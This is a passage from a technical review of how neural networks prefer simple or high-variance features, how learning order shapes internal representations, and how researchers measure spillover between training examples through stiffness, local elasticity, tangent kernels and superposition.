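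*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) describes a similar experiment in which the network again relied mainly on the digits, even after further training.

In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tested whether a network that ignores the photographs can be made to use them. A fully connected four-layer network first relied only on the digits. Yunis then took the three strongest singular directions of each weight matrix, restarted training from new weights and blocked updates along those directions. Each later round blocked three more. In the first round, the two strongest directions in the first layer were digit detectors, and in the next rounds the network learned finer and finer curves in the digits. Eventually it turned to the photographs, and swapping cars and trucks produced an error rate above 70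 per cent. Training error was near zero in every round, but error on new images rose.

The network could therefore learn from the photographs, but the digits had kept it from using them. This is consistent with the two features competing through a shared error. Switching to the Muon optimiser was not enough to make the network use the photographs.

The first networks may have represented the photographs to some extent without using them. A linear classifier fitted to the middle layers told cars from trucks with 65.1 per cent accuracy in early rounds and 69.3 per cent in late ones. The difference is about as large as the reported uncertainty of the later figure, and Yunis warns that the classifier was large enough to inflate both. The blocking method did not transfer to larger image networks, where groups trained with it reached 30.4 per cent accuracy on a related task, compared with 29.8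 per cent for networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Yunis suspects that the larger networks relearned the same features in rearranged form.

The digits in MNIST–CIFAR are simple, but their bright strokes on a black background also produce large, consistent differences between pixels. Either simplicity or strength in the input could therefore explain why the digits are available.

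Counting linear pieces is also hard outside artificial datasets. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how far a network's outputs depart from a straight line as the input changes gradually from one example to another. Among ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, those with simpler functions by this measure tended to have smaller gaps between training and test accuracy. But the measure describes a network's whole function, so it does not show which features in the data were more available.

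### Large variance and top eigenfunctions

If strength in the input is what matters, features that account for more of its variance should come first. Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Motion*, solved a case of this kind exactly. Their linear classifier receives examples from two clusters. Cluster membership is a shortcut, while the true label depends on another direction in the input. For step size η, the times needed to learn the two are

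1/(η(v + Δ)) for the shortcut  and  1/(ηΔ) for the core direction

where v measures how far apart the clusters are and Δ is the variance within them. In one example, v is 16 and Δ is 0.1, so the classifier learns the shortcut 161 times faster. It first aligns almost perfectly with the shortcut, which is right for 90 per cent of examples, and then turns to the core direction. Variance here determines when the classifier learns a feature, but not whether it relies on that feature in the end.

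The relative importance of variance and frequency can also change during training. When the same researchers gave two groups of examples different rules, the classifier at first improved faster on the group with higher variance. Later it favoured the group with the larger product of standard deviation and share of the data.

In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) derive a similar early advantage for features with higher explained variance. In their tests on coloured digits, the network learned colour early, and digit shape became dominant only later. Adding random noise to the images increased shortcut bias, while smaller batches reduced it. Their theory assumes that the network already contains separate parts for the shortcut and the core feature.

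The tangent kernel offers a more general definition. When it stays fixed, the error along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), so the network learns the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues first. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, calculated the eigenvalues for a linear network whose data form several clusters. If the cluster averages are at right angles, the eigenvalue for cluster k is

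λₖ = V + πₖ‖μₖ‖²

where πₖ is the cluster's share of the data, μₖ is its average input and V is the average variance within clusters. A feature shared by many examples therefore has a large eigenvalue, as does one that appears strongly in each example.

Their formula for the fully trained network implies each cluster direction ends with a value of πₖ‖μₖ‖²/λₖ when the target output has size 1. Suppose one cluster holds 90 per cent of the data, another holds 10 per cent, and both averages have length 1. If V is 0.01, the values are 0.99 and 0.91. If V is 1, they are 0.47 and 0.09. Scatter within the clusters thus preserves the larger cluster's advantage after training. Lim and colleagues therefore criticise Hermann and colleagues for assuming small variance, because real image datasets show considerable scatter.

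The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Lim and colleagues find that frequent features dominate even in a linear network, but that network has learned the best linear fit to unbalanced data. A measure of bias that subtracts the best classifier's reliance on a feature would count little or none of this dominance as excess reliance. Their result is also relevant to spectral decoupling, the output penalty from the work on starvation. As the penalty becomes very strong, the linear network's decision boundary approaches the one it would learn with squared error, which still favours the larger clusters.

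Lim and colleagues turn the kernel account into a measurement. A feature's availability is its alignment with the kernel:

gᵀKg / (‖g‖²‖K‖)

where K is the kernel between all pairs of examples and g lists the label that the feature alone would give each one. In a pretrained ResNet-18, shortcut labels for Waterbirds and CelebA had higher availability than the true labels. In a smaller network, a coloured patch's availability rose as the researchers enlarged it from 1 to 49 pixels.

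Two things weaken the ResNet-18 result as evidence. The researchers identified the shortcut labels from the trained network's mistakes, so they already knew that the network used them. The kernel also changes during training and may align with whatever the network is learning, so high alignment could be partly a result of learning the shortcut. The patch test is more informative because the researchers controlled the patch.

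### The shortest description

None of these accounts makes the amount of training data central. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare learning to sending the training labels in as few bits as possible. The sender must first describe a rule and then correct its mistakes, at a total cost of

L + N × c

where L is the length of the rule's description, N is the number of examples and c is the average number of bits needed per label once the rule is known. A simple but unreliable feature has a small L and a large c. If a colour rule costs 100 bits plus 0.5 per example, and a shape rule costs 2,000 bits plus 0.1 per example, colour is cheaper up to 4,750 examples and shape is cheaper beyond that.

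More data should therefore move a network from a simple shortcut to a more predictive core feature. If a complicated shortcut predicts the training labels even better than the core feature, the network should switch to it once there is enough data for the improved predictions to outweigh the shortcut's longer description. The network relies on the core feature at dataset sizes between these two transitions.

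Marty and colleagues tested both changes on handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks. Colour was a simple shortcut, while the watermarks came from a set of random patterns that the network had to memorise. As predicted, networks changed from colour to shape in one test and from shape to watermarks in the other. Making colour less reliable made the first change happen earlier, and adding more watermark patterns delayed the second. Across all the settings, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which the networks changed had a correlation of 0.976. The theory describes a sudden switch because it includes only rules that use one feature at a time, but the networks changed gradually.

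The shortest description of a neural network cannot be computed exactly, so the researchers estimated L by training networks on one feature at a time and adding up their extra errors on new examples before they had learned it. In practice, a "simple" feature is one that the network learns from few examples. The experiment shows that how quickly a network learns each feature alone, together with the features' predictivity, can forecast which one the network will rely on when both are present. It does not explain why one feature is easier to learn than another.

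This account also fits the results of Shah and colleagues. In MNIST–CIFAR, the digit predicts every label, so describing the photograph too would not shorten the total description, however much data there was. Their 95-per-cent input gives no information about a tenth of the examples, which adds about 0.1 bits per example to the description. A training set just large enough for networks to learn the seven-band inputs could still be far too small for those inputs to give the shorter total description. Repeating that experiment with much more data would test the account directly, because the networks should eventually switch to the seven-band inputs if it is correct.

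### A test with hidden parities

Parity problems help distinguish between some of these explanations. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained networks on random bit strings, each labeled by whether a hidden half of its bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Longer strings make the feature less available, while randomly flipping some labels makes it less predictive. Every bit varies equally, so input variance cannot explain why longer parities are harder to learn.

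The length of a feature's shortest possible description doesn't determine how easily a network learns it either. Suppose the feature is the parity of a hidden half of the bits in a 16-bit string. There are 12,870 possible halves, so specifying the right one takes about 14 bits, and an exhaustive search could find it from a few dozen examples. Yet a fully connected network with 8,000 examples learned parities reliably only up to 16 bits, or 22 bits with ten times as much data. The relevant measure is how hard the feature is for a particular network to learn, which is also what Marty and colleagues estimate.

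Unreliable labels hindered transformers less than fully connected networks, but long parities hindered them more. A feature's availability therefore depends on the network as well as the dataset. Paren did not isolate which part of the architecture was responsible, and the transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters and used different step sizes and regularisation.

Paren also tested whether networks choose the more predictive of two features when they have enough data. One parity had 8 bits and a predictivity of 0.85, while the other varied in length and predictivity. With at least 80,000 examples, both architectures learned to use the more predictive feature in every case, as the description-length account predicts. The transformers received more training steps as their datasets grew.

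Extra data could make the transformers worse when the number of training steps stayed the same. The table gives their accuracy on new examples of an 18-bit parity task.

| Training examples | Accuracy after 10,000 steps | Accuracy with steps in proportion to data |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 53.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 75.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 54.9% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.1% | 100.0% |

At 8,000 examples, both columns use 10,000 steps, so the five-point gap between them roughly indicates how much runs vary. With 80,000 examples and only 10,000 steps, accuracy was near chance even on the training data. This was because the transformer had not yet learned the feature, not because it had overfitted or learned a simpler rule. The formula L + N × c has no term for training steps, so it cannot predict this failure.

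A harder test combined one perfectly predictive parity with five shorter ones, each matching the label 60 per cent of the time. With 8,000 examples, both the fully connected networks and the transformers fitted the training data almost perfectly, but they generally failed to use the perfectly predictive parity once it had 10 or more bits. Training on fresh examples at every step improved the fully connected networks, as the description-length account would suggest, but the transformers often did worse, even with 100,000 steps.

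## Networks trained to report an easy and a hard feature: what learning order leaves behind

In the shortcut experiments, two or more features predicted a single label, so a network could neglect one of them and still perform well. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, instead gave each feature its own label and output, and made the features statistically independent so that none could be used to predict another's label. Each output has its own error, which rules out competition but still allows spillover through the shared hidden layers.

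In the basic case, the input is a string of random bits. One output must copy a particular bit, which even a linear model can do. The other must report the parity of four other bits, which is whether an odd number of them are ones. The remaining bits are noise. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers on 4,096 examples, using plain gradient descent. In most runs, they repeated the easy bit in four input positions to match the number of bits used for parity. This repetition would make a one-layer model learn the easy bit four times as fast, but runs with a single copy gave similar results.

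### How much of the activity a feature explains

Once both outputs are correct, any remaining difference between the features lies inside the network. The researchers therefore studied the last hidden layer, whose 64 units feed both outputs. Let h(x) be the list of these units' activities for input x, after subtracting their averages, and let f(x) be 1 or −1 depending on whether the feature is present. A linear regression finds the vector w that makes wf(x) as close as possible to h(x). The variance explained by the feature is

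R² = 1 − Σ‖h(x) − wf(x)‖² / Σ‖h(x)‖²

The researchers fitted w on one set of inputs and calculated R² on another. R² is 1 if the feature determines all the activity and about 0 if it predicts none of it.

Suppose a layer has two units, and the four combinations of an easy and a hard feature are equally common. The first unit's activity is 3 or −3, depending on the easy feature, and the second unit's is 1 or −1, depending on the hard one. The total variance is 9 + 1 = 10, so the easy feature explains 90 per cent of it and the hard feature 10 per cent. The network can still report both features perfectly, because the output layer can give the second unit a weight three times as large. A feature can therefore be fully represented in the output even if it explains little of the variance in the layer before it.

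### The easy feature keeps growing

The trained networks reached perfect accuracy on new examples for both features. A follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy bit explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the parity only around 5 per cent.

Before training, a linear classifier could already read the easy bit from the network's last hidden layer with at least 98 per cent accuracy. The network learned to report the easy bit perfectly almost as soon as training began, but took much longer to learn the parity. The activity that depended on the easy bit kept growing long after the network had learned to report that bit, especially while accuracy on the parity was rising fastest.

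Some growth would continue anyway because the cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, but that does not explain why the growth sped up as the network learned the parity. Learning the hard feature seems to have strengthened the easy one inside the network. Lampinen and colleagues do not identify the mechanism. In one network they examined unit by unit, the units that ended up with the most information about the parity had started with the most information about the easy bit. Their response to the easy bit also grew as they came to encode the parity.

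Networks with four outputs behaved similarly. Each easy feature explained more variance when more of the four features were hard, and each hard feature explained less when more were easy. Because the total was fixed, every extra hard feature replaced an easier one, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of adding hard features from that of removing easier ones.

### Training the hard feature first

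To find out how much of the gap came from learning order, the researchers trained some networks on one feature until they had mastered it, then added the other. Starting with the easy bit changed little, since networks learn it first anyway. Starting with the parity narrowed the gap. The parity explained more variance at first, but the easy bit overtook it soon after being added.

Another part of the explanation is that a network can compute parity in several ways. With two bits, parity is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one bit is 1. The table shows two pairs of hidden units, either of which can compute it.

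| Input bits | XOR | Method A: "at least one" unit | Method A: "both" unit | Method B: "only the first" unit | Method B: "only the second" unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Method A subtracts the second unit from the first, and method B adds its two units. Both always give the correct answer, but XOR explains only a third of the variance in each method's hidden units. The rest separates inputs with the same answer, such as (0, 0) and (1, 1) in method A.

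The researchers allowed for this by repeating the regression with a separate label for each of the 16 patterns that four bits can form. This captures any activity that depends on those four bits alone, whichever method the network uses. When a network had learned both features together, a large gap between them still remained. When it had learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature came out slightly ahead. Closing the gap required both a change in training order and a broader definition of what counts as encoding the hard feature.

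The broader definition favors the hard feature, because even in an untrained network the 16 patterns together explain more variance than the easy bit does. Some of the activity they account for may therefore be left over from the random initial weights and have no role in computing the parity.

### Prevalence and output position

In another experiment, networks learned two easy features and two parities. One feature of each kind was present in half of the examples and the other in a tenth. The networks reported all four with perfect accuracy, but each rare feature explained less variance than the common feature of the same kind. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that common features effectively receive more updates, so networks learn them earlier.

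Part of this difference may come from how variance is calculated. If a feature's presence shifts the activity by a distance d, and the feature occurs in a fraction p of the inputs, it contributes p(1 − p)d² to the variance. For the same shift, a feature present in a tenth of inputs contributes 36 per cent as much variance as one present in half.

The researchers trained transformers to read a string of letters and then report eight of its features one after another, shuffling the order of the reports across 128 datasets. In the last layer before the output, features reported earlier generally explained more variance. The order had little effect in the encoder, which reads the input.

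When the researchers introduced the eight features one at a time, activity related to a feature tended to grow before training on that feature began. They attribute this to the processing that all output positions share, so in this case interference through shared parameters helped features before they were trained.

The number of possible answers also mattered. In transformers that answered questions about simple English sentences, the identity of a noun, which had many possible answers, explained much more of the activity near the output than whether the noun was singular or plural.

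### Architecture and optimiser

In the networks trained on bits, adding layers or using smaller initial weights tended to widen the gap between easy and hard features. This fits the theory of deep linear networks, in which both changes make slow starts more pronounced. Layer width made little difference.

The influence of learning order had an exception in image classifiers, which the researchers trained to report the colour, texture and shape of a single object. A plain convolutional network learned colour first, and colour explained the most variance. ResNet-18, whose extra connections let signals skip layers, also learned colour first and shape last, but shape explained the most variance.

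The preference for shape also depended on the task. It weakened when each feature had two possible answers instead of ten, and the networks preferred colour and texture to shape when the images also contained two irrelevant objects. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that skip connections favour features that cover a large area, but similar connections did not change the result for networks trained on bits.

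Without dropout, all the optimisers tested gave a similar gap on the bit task. With moderate dropout, the gap persisted under SGD, but under Adam and most of the others it vanished or reversed by the end of training. Even in those runs, the easy feature dominated when parity accuracy had reached 90 to 95 per cent. Dropout made little difference in transformers trained on letter strings.

### Similar activity, different answers

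Many methods for studying networks concentrate on the activity with the highest variance. Principal component analysis, for instance, summarises the activity of many units with a few directions, starting with the direction of greatest variance. In the networks trained on one easy bit and one parity, the first two directions separated inputs only by the easy bit. When the researchers deleted all the other directions, the network still reported the easy bit perfectly, but its accuracy on the parity was at chance. Reporting the parity better than chance required at least four directions. Adding more easy features to the task generally pushed the parity into later directions.

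Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, has the same weakness. Neuroscientists use it to compare brains with networks because it does not require matching individual units. For each system, RSA measures how much the activity differs between every pair of inputs. It then correlates the two tables of differences.

In the two-unit example, an input with both features produces the activity (3, 1). Removing the hard feature changes the activity to (3, −1), a distance of 2. Removing the easy feature instead changes it to (−3, 1), a distance of 6. Inputs that share the easy feature therefore produce similar activities, even when the network must output different values for the hard feature. They also affect one another more in training, because the inner product of two inputs' activities is the output layer's contribution to the tangent kernel.

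Over many inputs, RSA gives a correlation of 0.96 between this network and one that represents only the easy feature, and 0.22 between this network and one that represents only the hard feature. If this network represented both features equally strongly, both correlations would be 0.68, although its outputs could be exactly the same.

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found that a network trained to output both an easy and a hard feature closely resembled one trained only on the easy feature. In the 2024 experiments, two networks trained on the same parities could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy features.

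This is partly because parity can be computed in several ways. Hermann and Lampinen showed that the two XOR methods give identical answers but produce negatively correlated tables of differences, with a correlation of −0.79 when Euclidean distance is used.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved a more general result for two-layer linear networks. For any invertible matrix Q, the first layer W₁ can be replaced with QW₁ and the second layer W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. This preserves the product W₂W₁, and hence every output, but can change the hidden activity almost arbitrarily. To illustrate this, they arranged a network's hidden activities in the shape of an elephant without changing its outputs.

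The task determines the similarities between inputs only under further conditions, such as when the weights are as small as possible. Robustness to noise in the weights guarantees this, but accuracy on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not. Parity networks with equally accurate outputs still differed according to what they had learned first, which suggests that ordinary training does not always reach such a solution.

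### When both features predict one label

The same easy and hard features interact differently when they share a label. Hermann and Lampinen trained two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on objects that varied in colour, shape and texture. They measured each feature's decodability, or how accurately a linear classifier can read it from a layer's activity. In untrained networks, colour was the most decodable, followed by shape and texture.

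When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, training left colour far more decodable than shape. In some layers, shape became less decodable than it had been before training. When shape and texture both predicted the label, shape ended up more decodable, and texture was sometimes less decodable than before training. In both pairs, the feature that was more decodable after training had also been more decodable before it.

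Training also made features unrelated to the label less decodable, so a fall in decodability alone does not prove competition. But the less available feature here predicted every label, and training made such features more decodable when no other feature predicted every label. The presence of a more available feature apparently caused training to make a useful feature less decodable, much as it did irrelevant ones.

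Hermann and Lampinen also ran a version with binary inputs, using 256 training examples. The hard feature, an XOR, matched the label 90 per cent of the time, and they varied how often an easy linear feature matched it. The network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature matched the label only 80 per cent of the time. Once the network stopped relying on the XOR, even nonlinear classifiers had trouble recovering it from the last hidden layer.

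When the easy feature matched the label 65 per cent of the time, the network learned it first, but the feature's decodability and its influence on the output both fell as the network learned the XOR. In the 2024 networks, by contrast, the activity tied to the easy bit grew while they learned the parity. One would expect this difference if features compete when they share a label but not when they have separate ones. The comparison is indirect, because the earlier study measured decodability and the later one measured variance explained, and a feature can be perfectly decodable while explaining very little variance.

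### Internal differences can become preferences

Lampinen and colleagues then tested whether the imbalance inside a network affects what later classifiers learn from it. They trained new classifiers on the internal activity of networks that had already learned both features, using a label that depended equally on the easy and hard features. When both features were weak predictors of the label, the classifiers used them about equally, but when both were strong predictors, the classifiers favoured the easy one.

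The one-layer learning rule explains this pattern. In the two-unit example, the activities have sizes 3 and 1, so the easy feature's learning rate in the new classifier is nine times the hard feature's. If the features always agree, the easy one overshadows the hard one and gains 90 per cent of the total value. Weak predictors disagree more often, which reduces this advantage. An imbalance that did not affect the original outputs can therefore produce a strong preference for the easy feature when someone reuses the network for another task.

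### What analysts can miss

A feature that explains little variance can still completely control the output that reports it. Lampinen and colleagues shifted a network's activity along the directions associated with the easy bit and the hard parity feature. A shift along either direction could reverse every answer about that feature without changing any answer about the other. The parity feature needed a smaller shift, so it may be more vulnerable to accidental disturbances.

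Language models show a similar mismatch. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) reduced the activity in the middle layers of GPT-2 to the eight directions, out of 768, that held about 95 per cent of the variance. The model's perplexity, which is higher when it predicts text less well, rose from 47 to 3,441. Keeping 256 directions and about 99.9 per cent of the variance still gave a perplexity of 145. Because the cuts affected several layers in a row, errors may have built up from one to the next.

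The problem also affects sparse autoencoders, a common tool for breaking a network's activity into interpretable parts. They are trained to minimise the squared error in reconstructing the activity, so they prioritise high-variance features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise argues that researchers need to measure a direction's variance separately from its effect on behaviour.

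Changing the activity and observing the output is a stronger test, but Lampinen and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers usually choose what to change by first looking for strong signals. They may then confirm that an easy feature matters without discovering the hard one. A large intervention on one feature can also mask the contribution of another. As a result, a field could study mainly the features that are easiest to see, which Lampinen and colleagues call a streetlight effect.

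Comparisons between brains are open to the same error. Neuroscientists often measure how accurately one person's brain activity predicts another's, treat that accuracy as the most they can expect from a model, and dismiss the unpredicted activity as noise. If two brains compute a hard feature in different ways, the unpredicted activity could contain an important part of the computation. In the paper's simulations, a network trained on several easy features matched networks trained on several hard features better than the hard-feature networks matched one another, yet it could not perform their tasks.

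Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted data without decrypting it, is an extreme case. Every intermediate result is unreadable without the key, but the decrypted answer is correct. A system can therefore compute with features that no simple analysis of its activity would find. This kind of calculation is usually too slow to be practical, which may be one reason trained networks tend to have more readable activity.

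Lampinen and colleagues still consider such analyses useful, since the features that dominate the activity do affect behaviour. They mainly recommend describing a system's behaviour as fully as possible and then checking which internal features account for each part of it. In the parity networks, this would quickly show that the easy feature does not account for the answers about parity, because changing it leaves all of them unchanged.

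## Image classifiers: measuring which inputs are learned together

Comparing the activity that two images produce measures only the output layer's contribution to spillover. Researchers can measure the whole effect by taking a gradient step on one image and recording the change on another. For a small step, they can get the same answer without altering the network by comparing the two images' gradients.

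A photograph contains many features, and researchers usually average over images of the same class or at a similar distance. Their results show which kinds of image affect one another, but not which features are responsible.

### Stiffness

Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019), in *Stiffness*, compared gradients of the loss. Let g₁ and g₂ be the loss gradients for two labelled images. A small step of size ε on the first image changes the two losses by approximately

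ΔL₁ = −ε g₁ · g₁  and  ΔL₂ = −ε g₁ · g₂

The first loss always falls. The second falls if the inner product of the gradients is positive, which makes the pair "stiff", and rises if it is negative. The researchers used two scores, each averaged over many pairs:

sign stiffness = sign(g₁ · g₂)  and  cosine stiffness = g₁ · g₂ / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

These scores are based on the loss, so they depend on the labels as well as on how much a step on one image changes the output for another. For a single output and squared loss, g₁ · g₂ equals the tangent kernel between the two images multiplied by both errors. Suppose a step on a cat image also raises the output for a dog image. The kernel is positive, but if the dog's output should fall, the stiffness is negative even though the network treats the two images as alike.

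Fort and colleagues trained each network, froze its weights and compared gradients on a fixed set of about 500 images, or 3,000 for data with 100 classes. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, a step on one image at first helped only images of the same class. Stiffness between classes rose as training progressed. Once a network began to overfit, stiffness within and between classes fell towards zero, so a step on one shirt no longer consistently helped other shirts. The pattern was similar for training and held-out images.

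The researchers also trained ResNet20, a small image classifier, on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The dataset groups related classes in fives, but the network never received the group labels. Stiffness was highest within a class and higher than usual between classes in the same group. It also showed a fainter division between living and non-living things. The researchers then fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to classify how two sentences relate. Stiffness between classes began below zero and rose towards zero. This would be expected if the sentences shared parameters but needed different answers.

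Within a class, stiffness also fell as the pixel distance between two images grew. The researchers fitted a line to estimate the distance at which stiffness reached zero, which they called the "dynamical critical length". This length shrank during training. It was also shorter in networks trained with a larger step size, even at the same training loss, so the step size affects how far an update spreads as well as how fast the network learns.

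*Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization* (2020) criticised cosine stiffness for discarding the size of the gradients. An image that the network already classifies confidently has a tiny gradient and barely affects any other, but its cosine with another image can still be close to 1. The paper also points out that the computation required appears to grow with the square of the number of images. Another limitation is that Fort and colleagues trained with Adam but compared raw gradients, which describe a plain gradient step instead of the one Adam would take. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) shows that Adam's updates require a version of the kernel that weights each parameter separately.

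### Local elasticity

He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, measured outputs instead of losses. If a step on x changes the weights from w to w⁺, their relative similarity is

|f(x′, w⁺) − f(x′, w)| / |f(x, w⁺) − f(x, w)|

For small steps, this is the absolute value of the ratio that Charpiat and colleagues use. A second version divides the change at x′ by the step size and the error on x, which gives approximately the tangent kernel itself, including its sign.

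A network is locally elastic if a training step on one input has a large effect on similar inputs and a gradually smaller effect on less similar ones. He and Su tested this on two artificial datasets whose points lie on curved shapes. In ReLU networks, the correlation between distance along the shape and relative similarity was −0.97 for one dataset and −0.92 for the other. In linear networks of the same size, the correlations were −0.48 and −0.14.

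They explain the difference with a two-layer network that has random weights and many units. The change at x′ relative to the change at x is approximately

(x · x′ + 1)/(‖x‖² + 1) × (the share of units active for x that are also active for x′)

A linear network has only the first factor. Suppose the input is a single number, with x = 1 and x′ = −3. The first factor is then −1, so a step that raises a linear network's output at 1 by 0.1 lowers its output at −3 by 0.1. In the ReLU network, only about 35 per cent of the units active for 1 are also active for −3, so the output at −3 falls by 0.035.

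Random weights produce only part of the effect. *Label-Aware Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) notes that in He and Su's experiments, models trained with a fixed tangent kernel were more locally elastic than linear models but far less so than real networks. It proposes kernels that account for the labels to narrow this gap.

He and Su trained networks to separate a mixture of two classes, such as the digits 7 and 9, from other images, using labels that did not distinguish the two classes. They then used the recorded similarities to sort the mixture into two groups. With a convolutional network and the kernel version of the measure, this method was more accurate than sorting by raw pixels on all six pairs of digits, by 6 to 41 percentage points. It did much worse on photographs, where the best result on any pair of CIFAR-10 classes was 63 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. A small ResNet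 showed little local elasticity even on digits. The evidence from real images is therefore much weaker than the correlations on artificial data.

The measures can give conflicting results for two inputs, A and B. Suppose A's kernel with itself is 1, B's kernel with itself is 0.25, and the kernel between them is 0.2. The output on A is too low, with an error of 1, and the output on B is too high, with an error of −0.5.

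| Measure | Step on A, effect on B | Step on B, effect on A |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent kernel | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Relative similarity | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Normalised kernel (cosine of output gradients) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cosine stiffness | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Only relative similarity shows that, for an equal change in the trained output, training on B affects A more than training on A affects B. The normalised kernel gives every input a similarity of 1 with itself, so it does not show that the network learns A four times as fast as B. For a classifier with many classes, each similarity score must also combine many outputs. *Envisioning Future Deep Learning Theories* (2021) does this for local elasticity by taking the square root of the summed squared changes in all class scores, which loses information about which classes' scores rose.

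A more recent alternative, *The Loss Kernel* (2025), examines weights close to the trained ones to see which examples are coupled through the network. For the image classifier Inception-v1, this method produced a map of the ImageNet photographs that matched the hierarchy of WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. It scales to ImageNet, but it describes the trained network, not the effect of a particular training step.

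Gradient comparisons are hard to scale. *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel* (2026) explains that storing the gradients takes one number per image, class and parameter. For 1,000 images, 10 classes and 11 million parameters, that is about 440 gigabytes at 32-bit precision.

### How the tangent kernel changes during training

All these scores describe a network at one moment, but the kernel of a practical network changes during training. *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) measured this change in ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using a distance that is 0 when two kernels differ only in overall size. Even with a constant step size, the kernel changed rapidly during the first few passes through the data, then slowly and at a steady rate.

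To find out when the kernel became useful, the researchers trained the network normally for a time, then replaced it with a linear approximation around its current weights. This freezes the kernel but lets training continue. Freezing it after 3 to 4 passes gave at most a third of the error from freezing it at the start. Freezing it after 30 to 90 of the 200 passes essentially matched the fully trained network. The comparison somewhat favours the frozen kernels, because the researchers stopped the linear training where test error was lowest.

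The kernel kept changing, so matching accuracy does not mean it had already reached its final form. The early changes also depended partly on chance. Fort and colleagues copied networks at different points in training, then trained each copy on different random batches. Copies made at the start ended up with less similar kernels than copies made a few passes through the data later. Two runs with the same data and initial weights can therefore produce different patterns of spillover.

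Guo and colleagues examined how the normalised kernel changed when convolutional networks were trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. At first, similarities were scattered across classes. After training, they were high within each class and near zero between classes. But the comparison used only ten images per class, and the structure did not extend to unfamiliar inputs. When a network was trained on the digits 0 to 4, its gradients formed separate clusters for those digits but not for 5 to 9. In another test, the letters M, N, U, V and A had uniformly low similarity to the digits.

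A kernel measured after training also misses the spillover from earlier in training. Guo and colleagues build on a theorem by Pedro Domingos, which expresses the final output as the initial output plus a sum over all training examples and all moments in training. Each term is the kernel multiplied by the error at that moment. Most of the error disappears early, so the early kernel can matter more than the final one. Suppose that the kernel of A with itself is always 1, while the kernel between A and B is 0.5 until the output on A reaches 0.8 and 0 from then on. Training A from 0 to 1 then raises B from 0 to 0.4, even though the final kernel between them is 0.

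In some networks the kernel hardly moves. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, trained models of the form

F(x) = α[f(x) − f₀(x)]

where f₀ is the network's output before training. If α is large, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the labels, so the gradients stay almost the same. This is lazy training, and a table of spillover made at the start remains accurate to the end. If α is small, the weights must move further and the kernel changes, which Geiger and colleagues call feature training. In a network of width h, the boundary between the two lies at an α proportional to 1/√h, so at the same α, wider networks are lazier.

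A changing kernel does not always reduce errors. Fully connected networks generally made fewer errors with lazy training, while convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 made fewer with feature training. Predicting spillover may not require a frozen kernel. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) relies on the weaker assumption that training on an example continues to affect the same other examples most, even if the size of the effects changes. The ResNet20 measurements do not settle whether this holds, because the distance between two kernels does not show whether they rank pairs of examples in the same order.

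### Superposition

Training on one cat unsurprisingly affects other cats, but spillover between unrelated features needs another explanation. One candidate is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of neuron activity. A layer with n neurons can have only n directions at right angles to each other, so if it stores more than n features, some of their directions must overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that superposition happens in small artificial networks but left open how closely those networks resemble real ones.

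Suppose features A and B produce activity along directions a and b, each of length 1, with a cosine of 0.3 between them. The output is w · a for A and w · b for B, and only the output weights w change in training. If w starts at 0, training on A alone until its output reaches 1 gives w = a, which also raises B's output to 0.3.

Training on B with a target of 0 can remove this spillover, because the weights w = (a − 0.3b)/0.91 give exactly 1 for A and 0 for B. A layer with more features than neurons cannot make every such correction. If three features share two neurons, with their directions 120 degrees apart, then c = −a − b, so any weights that give 1 for A and 0 for B also give −1 for C. That error reaches the output unless a later nonlinear unit blocks negative values.

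The toy model in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) passes 20 features through 5 neurons. If it stored all 20 with equal strength, the root-mean-square cosine between pairs of features would be at least 0.40. Such a network can reduce this overlap by storing some features weakly or dropping them.

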